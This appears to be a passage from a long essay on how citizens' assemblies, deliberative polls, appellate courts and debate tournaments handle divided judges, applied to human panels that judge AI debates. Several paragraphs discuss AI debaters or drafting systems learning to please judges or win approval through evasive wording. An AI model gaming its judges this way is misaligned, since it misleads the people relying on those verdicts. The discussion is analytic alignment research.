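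The government put the question to a referendum in May 2018, and 66.4% of voters agreed to replace the amendment with a clause letting parliament regulate abortion, as the Assembly had recommended. Later that year, parliament legalised abortion on request up to twelve weeks of pregnancy. The referendum shows that most voters were willing to accept the conclusion a small group had reached after five weekends of evidence, though it doesn't prove that the Assembly was right about abortion. The vote was also not an independent check on the Assembly's conclusion, because campaigners could cite its recommendation as a reason to vote yes.

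### France's range of opinions

The French convention had 184 members and met for 27 days between December 2022 and April 2023. The prime minister asked whether the existing framework for end-of-life care suited the situations people faced or needed changes. Members worked in pairs, in groups of 10, 30 and 60, and in the full chamber. The organisers reshuffled the groups at random each session until partway through the convention, when members formed groups around shared opinions.

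When asked whether France should allow assisted dying at all, 76% said yes, 23% said no and 1% abstained. They then chose the form they thought most suitable. In assisted suicide the patient takes the lethal substance herself, while in euthanasia someone else gives it to her.

| Preferred form | Share |
|---|---|
| Assisted suicide or euthanasia, as the patient chooses | 40% |
| Assisted suicide, with euthanasia as an exception | 28% |
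| None (opposed to assisted dying) | 18% |
| Assisted suicide only | 10% |
| Euthanasia only | 3% |
| Abstained | 1% |

No form won a majority. The convention's report describes a 68% majority for combining the two practices, which comes from adding the first two rows. That description is fair, but it does not resolve the main disagreement between those rows.

From least to most permissive, 18% of members wanted no assisted dying, 10% wanted assisted suicide only, 28% wanted assisted suicide with an exception for euthanasia, and 40% wanted a free choice. The running total passes 50% at the third option, so that was the median member's choice. The 3% who wanted only euthanasia don't fit on this scale, but they are too few to change the median. If members preferred options closer to their own favourite, the median option would have beaten any other in a head-to-head vote, although only 28%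 put it first. This is an inference, because the convention did not collect full rankings.

Parliament eventually chose the same form. Under the law it adopted in July 2026, patients administer the substance themselves, and a doctor or nurse may do so only if the patient physically can't, according to Vidal's *La proposition de loi sur l'aide à mourir définitivement adoptée* (2026). The match shows that a count of first choices can be a poor guide to where a divided group might settle, though it doesn't show that the convention caused Parliament's choice.

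### How the convention recorded its minorities

According to its report, the convention's members did not seek consensus. Eight groups, from opponents of any assisted dying to supporters of access without medical conditions, set out their positions. The opponents argued that the existing law, if fully applied, would cover the great majority of cases, and that legalisation would endanger vulnerable people. They also said that some members had moved towards their view partly because of testimony from carers who refused to cause death.

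Ballots about procedure also let members choose "opposed to assisted dying" instead of answering yes or no or abstaining. On whether a patient must be free to change her mind until the last moment before an assisted suicide, 85.0% said yes, 3.8% said no, 10.0% chose "opposed to assisted dying" and 1.3% abstained. Without that option, an opponent would have had to endorse part of a practice she rejected or vote against a safeguard. Since 23% had opposed assisted dying outright, many opponents seem to have supported the safeguard anyway.

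Members also scored 19 detailed models of access out of five. Only 10% thought assisted suicide alone was the best form, but the strictest version of it averaged 3.26. That version required an incurable illness, physical suffering that treatment could not relieve, and death expected within days or months. Its score suggests that many members could tolerate a policy they would not have chosen.

According to CESE's *Fin de vie* (2026), 92% of the members approved the final report, which recorded a majority for assisted dying, although 23% had opposed it. If the same people took part in both votes, at least 15% of the members opposed assisted dying but still approved the report. They had good reasons to approve it, because it printed their case and contained 65 proposals for better end-of-life care, nearly all of which had won at least two-thirds support.

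The disagreement continued in parliament. A government bill lapsed when the president dissolved the National Assembly in 2024, and the Senate rejected the next bill three times, according to Boursorama's *Après des années de débats, le Parlement approuve l'"aide à mourir* (2026). The National Assembly, which had the final vote, passed it by 291 votes to 241, with 29 abstentions. Supporters made up about 55% of those voting for or against, compared with 77% in the convention. In August 2026 the Constitutional Council upheld the law with reservations, according to RTL's *Une forme d'assistance au suicide sous conditions* (2026). Bruno Retailleau, leader of the main conservative party, has promised to review the law after a year if he becomes president, and may then put it to a referendum.

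### Whether discussion puts opinions in order

Deliberative polls provide better measurements than a single assembly. Researchers interview a random sample, invite its members to a weekend of small-group discussions and sessions with competing experts, and then repeat the interview. List, Luskin and colleagues used nine such polls to test whether discussion makes majority cycles less likely (*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, 2013).

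They measured how close a group comes to single-peaked preferences, which rule out cycles, by finding the largest share of members whose rankings all fit one left-to-right ordering of the options. For the judges who disagreed about traffic plans P, Q and R, this share is 2/3, the lowest possible value for three options when nobody is indifferent. If the fairness judge still ranked R first but changed her ranking from R, Q, P to R, P, Q, the share would rise to 1 and plan P would beat each rival by two votes to one.

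The polls covered 13 issues, which List and colleagues sorted by how much public attention each had already received.

| Prior public attention | Issues | Average before | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (such as electricity policy in Texas) | 7 | 0.486 | +0.141 |
| Moderate (the goals of that policy) | 3 | 0.308 | +0.116 |
| High (such as the British monarchy) | 3 | 0.751 | −0.006 |

Across all 13 issues the measure rose by 0.101 on average, which means people came to see the choice in a more similar way. But they usually didn't agree more about the best option. List and colleagues' index of agreement fell by 0.046 on average and rose on only four issues.

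The last row is the most relevant to a panel on moral questions, and it is discouraging. List and colleagues suggest that people had already organised their views on well-known issues. That can't be the whole explanation, because 0.751 is not far above the minimum of 0.667 for three options, which left plenty of room to improve. The average also doesn't show that, on these three issues, the measure rose by 0.081 among people who knew more at the end and fell by 0.106 among those who knew less. Learning may therefore help even on familiar questions, although this is only three issues, and people who learn a lot may differ in other ways too.

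This matters only if the panel has to choose among several options, such as traffic plans. Even then, it is hard for people with different values to share one ordering of the options. A planner may order the plans from light to heavy restrictions, while Judge 5 cares mainly about who pays. Using the planner's ordering could require her to set aside her main concern.

### Agreement about what counts

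In *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (2006), the political theorists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer describe meta-consensus, a kind of agreement that leaves more room for such differences. People who reach it accept one another's values as legitimate and one another's disputed beliefs as credible, and they agree on which options are worth considering. They need not agree on which value, belief or option should prevail. The car-ban judges already agree on the facts. They would reach meta-consensus about values if Judge 1 accepted that freedom of movement is a legitimate reason to oppose the ban, even though she gives it less weight than Judge 4 does.

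Niemeyer, Dryzek and two colleagues later tried to measure whether deliberation makes people's preferences follow more consistently from their reasons. *How Deliberation Happens* (2024) applies their Deliberative Reason Index to 19 forums. Participants rate a list of considerations and rank several policies. For each pair of participants, the researchers compare how similar their considerations are with how similar their rankings are. The index is high when pairs' rankings are about as similar as their considerations.

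The index rose in the great majority of the forums. It rose most where organisers first built the group and its norms for discussion. The prospect of directly affecting policy may have made people reason less well when they discussed complex questions without that preparation. Judges whose verdicts train an AI system are in a similar position.

On a yes-or-no question, the index would give a lower score to a pair like Judges 4 and 5, who both reject the ban but for different reasons. Sunstein would see nothing wrong with their agreeing this way. But if they also ranked the weekend ban and the charge on older cars, their votes would show a difference that the yes-or-no vote hides. Judge 4 finds the charge the least bad of the three measures and the weekend ban the worst, while Judge 5 ranks them in the opposite order.

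### An AI system that drafts the group's statement

Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether AI could draft a group's shared statement in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Their system is called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question, and a language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system uses these rankings in a simulated election to select one. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the system produces a revised version.

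The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. The pattern also appeared in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample. Successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority, according to an analysis of the texts.

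The 56% preference was a modest lead over the human mediators, who were ordinary participants and not professionals. A more serious limitation for a panel is that a statement can win approval by avoiding the decision. All five car-ban judges might endorse "the city should cut pollution while protecting people who depend on their cars", and the council would still not know whether to ban cars. A system that learns to win approval for its wording has much the same incentive as a debater that learns to please its judges. It would be safer to have the system draft the majority's and the minority's reasons separately after the vote, and let each side correct its own statement.

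### Framing, self-selection and social pressure

Critics of assemblies argue that organisers can influence the result through the question and the choice of experts. Ireland's Pro Life Campaign called the Assembly a "farce" that had given up any pretence of balance, according to Newstalk's *Citizens Assembly report on Eighth Amendment delivered to government*. Amnesty International answered that the result matched public opinion, but it was campaigning for change and had commissioned the poll it relied on.

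The critics have a point, because members can't tell that an expert has been left out if they have never heard of that expert. Letting members request experts and rewrite the ballot, as the French and Irish assemblies did to different degrees, reduces the organisers' control but doesn't remove it. AI debate has one advantage here, since each debater has a reason to mention evidence that an organiser might leave out. But a debater has no reason to object to a question that favours its own side.

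Volunteers may also differ from people who decline. The French organisers balanced the convention by sex, age, type of area, region, education and occupation, but not by opinion on assisted dying. If 60% of the public supports a proposal and supporters are one and a half times as likely as opponents to accept an invitation, supporters will make up 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4), or 69%, of the volunteers. Deliberative polls can detect this bias because researchers interview people before inviting them. A developer hiring judges could similarly measure applicants' value weights first and compare them with the public's.

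Finally, people may agree because they feel pressure to, but nearly a quarter of the French members still opposed assisted dying after 27 days together. The fall in agreement in List and colleagues' polls is also evidence against a general pull towards one opinion. There could still be pressure within particular groups, with some drifting one way and some the other. In *Deliberative Distortions*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues describe domination, in which a group moves towards the views of its more privileged members. A developer could check for this by having judges vote privately before and after discussion, then seeing whether those who switch consistently move towards the views of the most educated or most talkative judges.

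### What a panel could borrow

The graded ballot is the simplest practice to copy. The car-ban judges could say whether they support the ban, could live with it, would support it only with changes, or reject it in any form. Judge 5 would then report that she would support the ban if it came with free bus passes, instead of just voting "no". The panel should still decide by counting votes, because averaging the grades would give judges a reason to exaggerate. The French members had less reason to exaggerate when they scored the 19 models, because their scores were only advice to the government.

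A panel can also publish its vote shares, which a developer can use in training. If the ban wins by three to two, its advocate could receive a reward of 0.6 and its opponent 0.4, instead of 1 and 0. Debaters would have the same incentives as when a randomly drawn judge decides, but chance would not affect the council's decision.

Judges 4 and 5 should write separate minority reports, because a joint report would merge their objections about freedom of movement and the burden on poorer commuters into one general objection. Training could then reward the system for explaining these objections accurately when someone asks about the ban. Minority reports would require more work, so in long training runs a developer might collect them only from a sample of split verdicts.

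The bus pass example shows that who controls the question matters at least as much as the ballot. Judges could propose changes to the question before voting on it, as in the Irish example. The debaters would then need another round to argue about any new option, since nobody would have tested the claims behind it.

These practices come from bodies that work much more slowly than a panel judging AI debates would. The French convention used 184 people for 27 days, or 4,968 person-days. At seven hours a day, that is enough time for five judges to spend an hour on each of almost 7,000 debates. The convention voted on well over a hundred proposals, but they all concerned one subject, and its members had months to think between sessions.

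Parliaments and voters can also reject an assembly's advice, and the French law went through years of further argument before it passed. A training system, by contrast, acts on each verdict immediately. Campaigners usually get only one or two chances to persuade an assembly, while AI debaters can use thousands of verdicts to learn what persuades a pool of judges. A developer could still convene an assembly for a few decisions that apply to every debate, such as which considerations both sides must address.

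## How advocates address divided courts and debating panels

Lawyers at the United States Supreme Court know who will judge them, and they can study each justice's record before writing a brief (a written argument) because the nine justices serve for years, publish their reasons and vote by name. The theory of debaters' incentives predicts that skilled advocates will aim at the median judge, and these briefs are a natural place to look for evidence of that.

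### Finding the median justice

Martin, Quinn and Epstein (2005), in *The Median Justice on the U.S. Supreme Court*, estimated which justice was most likely to have held the middle position in each of the Court's yearly terms since 1937. In *The "Rehnquist" Court (?)* they outline the method, which uses votes to place every justice on a line, usually read as running from liberal to conservative. The probability that a justice votes for a given side is

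Φ(α + βθ)

Here θ is the justice's position, α measures how attractive that side of the case is to all the justices, and β measures how sharply the case divides them along the line. The function Φ, taken from the bell curve, turns the total into a probability. A computer finds the values that best fit all the votes.

The median justice is sometimes easy to identify. In the 2003 term, Sandra Day O'Connor was the median with probability 0.999. In the 1993 term, Anthony Kennedy was the most likely median, but he was only 3.24 times as likely as O'Connor, because their estimated positions were close (0.716 for him and 0.845 for her). In a case with α = −0.5 and β = 1, Kennedy would vote for a given side with probability 0.59 and O'Connor with probability 0.63, so it takes many votes to tell two such justices apart.

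The median justice need not be moderate. Axios (2022) identified Brett Kavanaugh as the median of a Court whose centre was well to the right. The median justice also does not always cast the deciding vote. *What moves the Supreme Court's 'swing' justices?* (Segelken, 2013) describes a study in which Peter Enns and a co-author examined hundreds of decisions from 1953 to 2009 and found that, in a substantial number of cases, the pivotal justice was not the ideological median.

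One reason may be that a court's median judge can change from one issue to the next. On the car-ban panel, Judge 2 is the median for the original ban, but Judge 3 is the median for the charge on older cars. A lawyer who tailored an argument to the court's overall median could therefore be addressing the wrong judge.

### Whether lawyers aim at the swing justice

Lawyers say they target the swing justice. Feuer (2018) writes in *Briefing in the US Supreme Court post-Kennedy* that advocates in polarizing cases spent more than a decade designing their arguments to appeal to Justice Kennedy above all. In *Super Medians*, Epstein and Jacobi (2008) quote the lawyer Kathleen Sullivan, who called the briefs in a case about Guantanamo detainees "love letters to Justice Kennedy". A reporter at the oral argument in that case noticed both sides concentrating on him. Both sides can't have succeeded, so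 their attention is weak evidence that targeting works.

Kennedy's voting record doesn't settle the question either. Epstein and Jacobi found him in the majority in all 24 cases decided five to four in the 2006 term, but a justice in the middle would usually be on the winning side even if no lawyer had tailored arguments to him.

Epstein and Jacobi argue that a median judge's power depends on how close the nearest colleagues are. Hugo Black, the median in the 1965 term, had several justices close to him and was in the majority in only five of ten such cases. They advise lawyers to concentrate on the median when that judge is isolated, but to look for other majorities when others are close to the median. By that reasoning, the car ban's opponent has some choice about which judges to persuade, because Judges 1, 2 and 3 all have scores between 0.4 and 0.9. The ban's advocate has much less choice,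 since the nearest replacement for Judge 2 is Judge 5, at −1.8.

Citation counts show no clear sign that advocates target particular justices. Feldman's *The biggest names on the briefs* counted whose opinions the parties cited in all 191 of their main briefs from the 2024 term. John Roberts had the most, with 437 pages of citations, followed by Antonin Scalia with 387 and Clarence Thomas with 307. Scalia had died in 2016, and four of the eight leading names were no longer on the Court. Kavanaugh was not among the eight, but he had had much less time to write opinions, and lawyers have to cite whichever opinion governs their subject. A fair test would compare citations of each justice with the number of relevant opinions that justice had written.

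Sim, Routledge and Smith (2014), in *The Utility of Text*, modelled the choices behind briefs more directly. They studied 2,074 cases and the amicus briefs that outside groups filed in them. In their model, a group chooses which issues to emphasise to win as many votes as possible, but is penalised for straying from the parties' own account of the case. Including this motive raised the model's accuracy in predicting which justices would vote together from 0.690 to 0.742. This suggests that the briefs reflect strategy in ways that help predict votes, though predicting a unanimous vote in every case scored 0.714.

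The model gives all nine votes equal value, so it doesn't test whether groups aim at the median. This would be hard to test even with better data, because an advocate who wants as many votes as possible would often aim at nearly the same judges as one who only wants a majority.

Schoenherr (2020), in *Attorneys, Merits Briefs, and U.S. Supreme Court Decision Making*, analysed more than 3,000 briefs to see when lawyers propose a new legal approach rather than rely on the prevailing one. She found that lawyers choose strategically, looking for signs of how the justices will respond, and that their choice can affect votes. Among other influences, she examined how close the lower court's decision was to the Supreme Court's median. The study is good evidence that lawyers adapt to the Court, but they could make the same choices with all nine justices in mind rather than particular ones.

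Showing that an argument changed a vote is harder still. McAtee and McGuire (2007) give the example of *McCulloch v. Maryland*, the 1819 case about the Bank of the United States. Chief Justice John Marshall may have used an advocate's arguments in his opinion, but the Court was widely expected to support the bank before it heard them. Corley (2023) reports that briefs better grounded in precedent and stronger oral arguments are associated with more votes. This finding supports good advocacy in general but offers little guidance on which judges to address.

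Pivotal justices may also be hard to persuade. Clark, Montagnes and Spenkuch (2022) found that a justice's ideology predicts her vote better when that vote is pivotal. Enns and his co-author argue that swing justices rely less on their attitudes than their colleagues do, according to the abstract published in The Monkey Cage's *The Swing Justice* (2013). These claims are compatible because the first compares a justice with herself in other cases and the second compares her with her colleagues. If both are right, the swing justice may be the most persuadable member of the Court but less persuadable than usual when her vote is pivotal.

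Lawyers may aim at the median justice and fail, and no one could tell from the votes alone that they had tried. Court cases also mix disputes about facts, law and values, so a justice who changes sides may have accepted a new reading of a statute without caring any more or less about freedom.

### Three-judge panels in the appeals courts

The Supreme Court nearly always sits with all its members, so researchers can't easily see how a justice would vote among different colleagues. The federal appeals courts usually decide cases in panels of three, drawn more or less at random from a larger group of judges. *Are Judges Political?* (2006), by Sunstein, David Schkade, Lisa Ellman and Andres Sawicki, uses these changing panels to study how judges vote among different colleagues. It takes the party of the president who appointed each judge as a rough guide to that judge's leanings.

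In many areas of law, including sex discrimination and environmental regulation, a judge's votes depended on her colleagues' party as well as her own. A judge who sat with two appointees of the other party tended to vote more as they did. Judges on panels appointed entirely by one party voted more strongly in that party's usual direction. If 60% of a court's judges come from one party, 28% of randomly drawn three-judge panels will have members from only one party.

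The pattern had exceptions that matter for a panel divided over values. On abortion and capital punishment, judges' votes differed by party but barely depended on who sat with them. This fits the suggestion that people yield less on strong moral convictions than on other questions, but doesn't prove it, because those cases also differ from the others in their law and facts.

A vote with the majority also doesn't show that a judge has changed her mind. She may think a dissent isn't worth the effort, or her colleagues may have softened their opinion to win her support.

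### When a majority agrees on the winner but not the reason

A Supreme Court opinion normally sets a rule for lower courts only if a majority of the justices accept its reasoning. When five justices agree on who wins but not on why, lawyers call the leading opinion a plurality opinion. In *Marks v. United States* (1977), the Court told lower courts in such cases to follow the position of the justices who supported the result "on the narrowest grounds".

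The rule works when one judge's reason is a narrower version of another's. If one judge would allow any traffic restriction that improves health, and another would allow it only if it also spares poorer commuters, the second position is narrower because it covers only proposals that both would accept. But Judge 2 supports the charge on older cars and rejects the weekend ban, while Judge 3 does the reverse, so neither has the narrower ground. The Court has had the same difficulty. In *Nichols v. United States* (1994) it admitted that the test was easier to state than to apply, and in *Hughes v. United States* (2018) it took a case that raised the problem but decided the case on another point.

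*Apodaca v. Oregon* (1972) is a real example of the discursive dilemma. The Supreme Court had to decide whether a state could convict people of crimes without a unanimous jury. Five justices believed that the Sixth Amendment required unanimity in federal trials, and eight believed that it required the same of state juries as of federal ones. Together, those premises imply that non-unanimous state convictions were unconstitutional. Yet the Court upheld them by five votes to four, because Lewis Powell accepted the first premise and rejected the second. States could convict on divided jury votes until the Court reversed itself in *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020).

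An advocate who cares about the rule as well as the result may need to persuade a different judge. *Who Controls the Content of Supreme Court Opinions?* (Carrubba, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) presents a model in which opinions tend to reflect the median of the majority rather than the median of the whole Court. For the car ban, that would be Judge 3 rather than Judge 2. *Precedent and Bargaining on the U.S. Supreme Court* (Cape and Kastellec, 2026) describes a continuing dispute over whether the Court's median, the majority's median or the opinion's author has the most control over an opinion's content. The dispute matters for AI debate only if training uses the panel's reasons.

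### What a single judge leaves to chance

Many courts assign a case to one judge, as most AI debate experiments do. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, who decide whether people charged with crimes can go free before trial without paying bail up front. The magistrates refused this kind of release in 82.5% of the 22,361 cases studied.

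The researchers paired cases with similar charges, ages and criminal records. The outcomes were the same about 76% of the time when one magistrate had decided both cases, and about 55% of the time when two different magistrates had. Two magistrates who each refused 82.5% of people at random would agree 71% of the time, so it is doubtful that 55% is close to random guessing, as Manchanda and colleagues say. The 55% figure probably means that some magistrates are much stricter than others. The paired cases were also only similar, and the court data lacked details that the magistrates had heard.

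Most magistrates were fairly predictable individually. The researchers set aside the cases that none of their models could explain, about 18%. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, short sets of rules reproduced at least 85% of the remaining decisions. Age mattered to all 21 and earlier warrants to 19, but to different degrees. This looks much like a panel whose members weigh values differently, except that magistrates also have to predict who will fail to return to court, and they may disagree about that too.

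A panel's decision depends less than a single judge's on who happens to be drawn, but how much less varies with how divided the judges are. The table gives the chance that a majority of randomly drawn judges votes against the view of the larger camp.

| Larger camp's share of judges | One judge | Three judges | Five judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| 60% | 40% | 35% | 32% |

On a question with 60% support, like the car ban, using five judges instead of one takes five times as much human work and removes only about a fifth of the risk.

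### Judges and panels in competitive debating

Competitive debaters often know more about their judges than lawyers do. On the American school and college circuits, many judges publish a "paradigm", a statement of how they decide. A "policymaker" judge compares the costs and benefits of a proposal, much as the car-ban judges do. A "stock issues" judge expects the side proposing a change to establish all of several required points, so a large benefit can't make up for failing on one. The same speech can therefore win before a policymaker judge and lose before a stock issues judge, even if both believe every factual claim in it.

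Some tournaments also let teams rank the judges, then try to assign judges whom both teams rank highly and about equally. In the car ban example, this would tend to select the median judge. The ban's advocate would rank the judges 1, 3, 2, 5, 4 from best to worst, and its opponent would rank them in reverse, so only Judge 2 would have the same place on both lists. Judge 2 alone would reach the same decision as a majority vote, and Judges 4 and 5 would have no say. The effect is weaker in real tournaments because teams usually argue both sides of a topic over several rounds and rank judges mainly by the style of argument the judges like.

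Knockout rounds often have three or more judges who vote separately, so a team can win without persuading all of them. Coaches commonly advise debaters facing a mixed panel of three to work out which two votes they can win and accept losing the third. Theory predicts this strategy under majority rule, but the evidence that debaters use it is anecdotal. Split decisions couldn't confirm it, since judges with different judging philosophies would split even if debaters ignored those differences. A tournament could test it by announcing the panel in advance for a randomly chosen half of its rounds and comparing the speeches with those in the other half.

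British Parliamentary debating, the format of the world universities championship, leaves less room for this. Teams don't choose their judges, who are supposed to decide as an ordinary intelligent voter would. The judges discuss the debate, try to agree, and vote if they can't. This shared standard can reduce differences in style, but it doesn't specify how much an ordinary voter should care about freedom.

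Scoring speeches again raises the problem of comparing judges' scales. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had AI models rate 631 opening speeches that 15 people had each rated from 1 to 5. Large models often ranked the speeches much as people did but spread their scores differently. One model, Qwen-2.5-72B, gave speeches by human experts about 4, as people did, but gave speeches by GPT-2, an early language model, about 1.5, almost two points below the human average. The gap between its scores for the two kinds of speech was roughly four times the gap between people's scores. Although the model preferred the same speeches as people did, on a mixed panel that averaged scores it would have had about as much influence over that comparison as four people. If the panel instead counted which speech each judge preferred, the model would have one vote.
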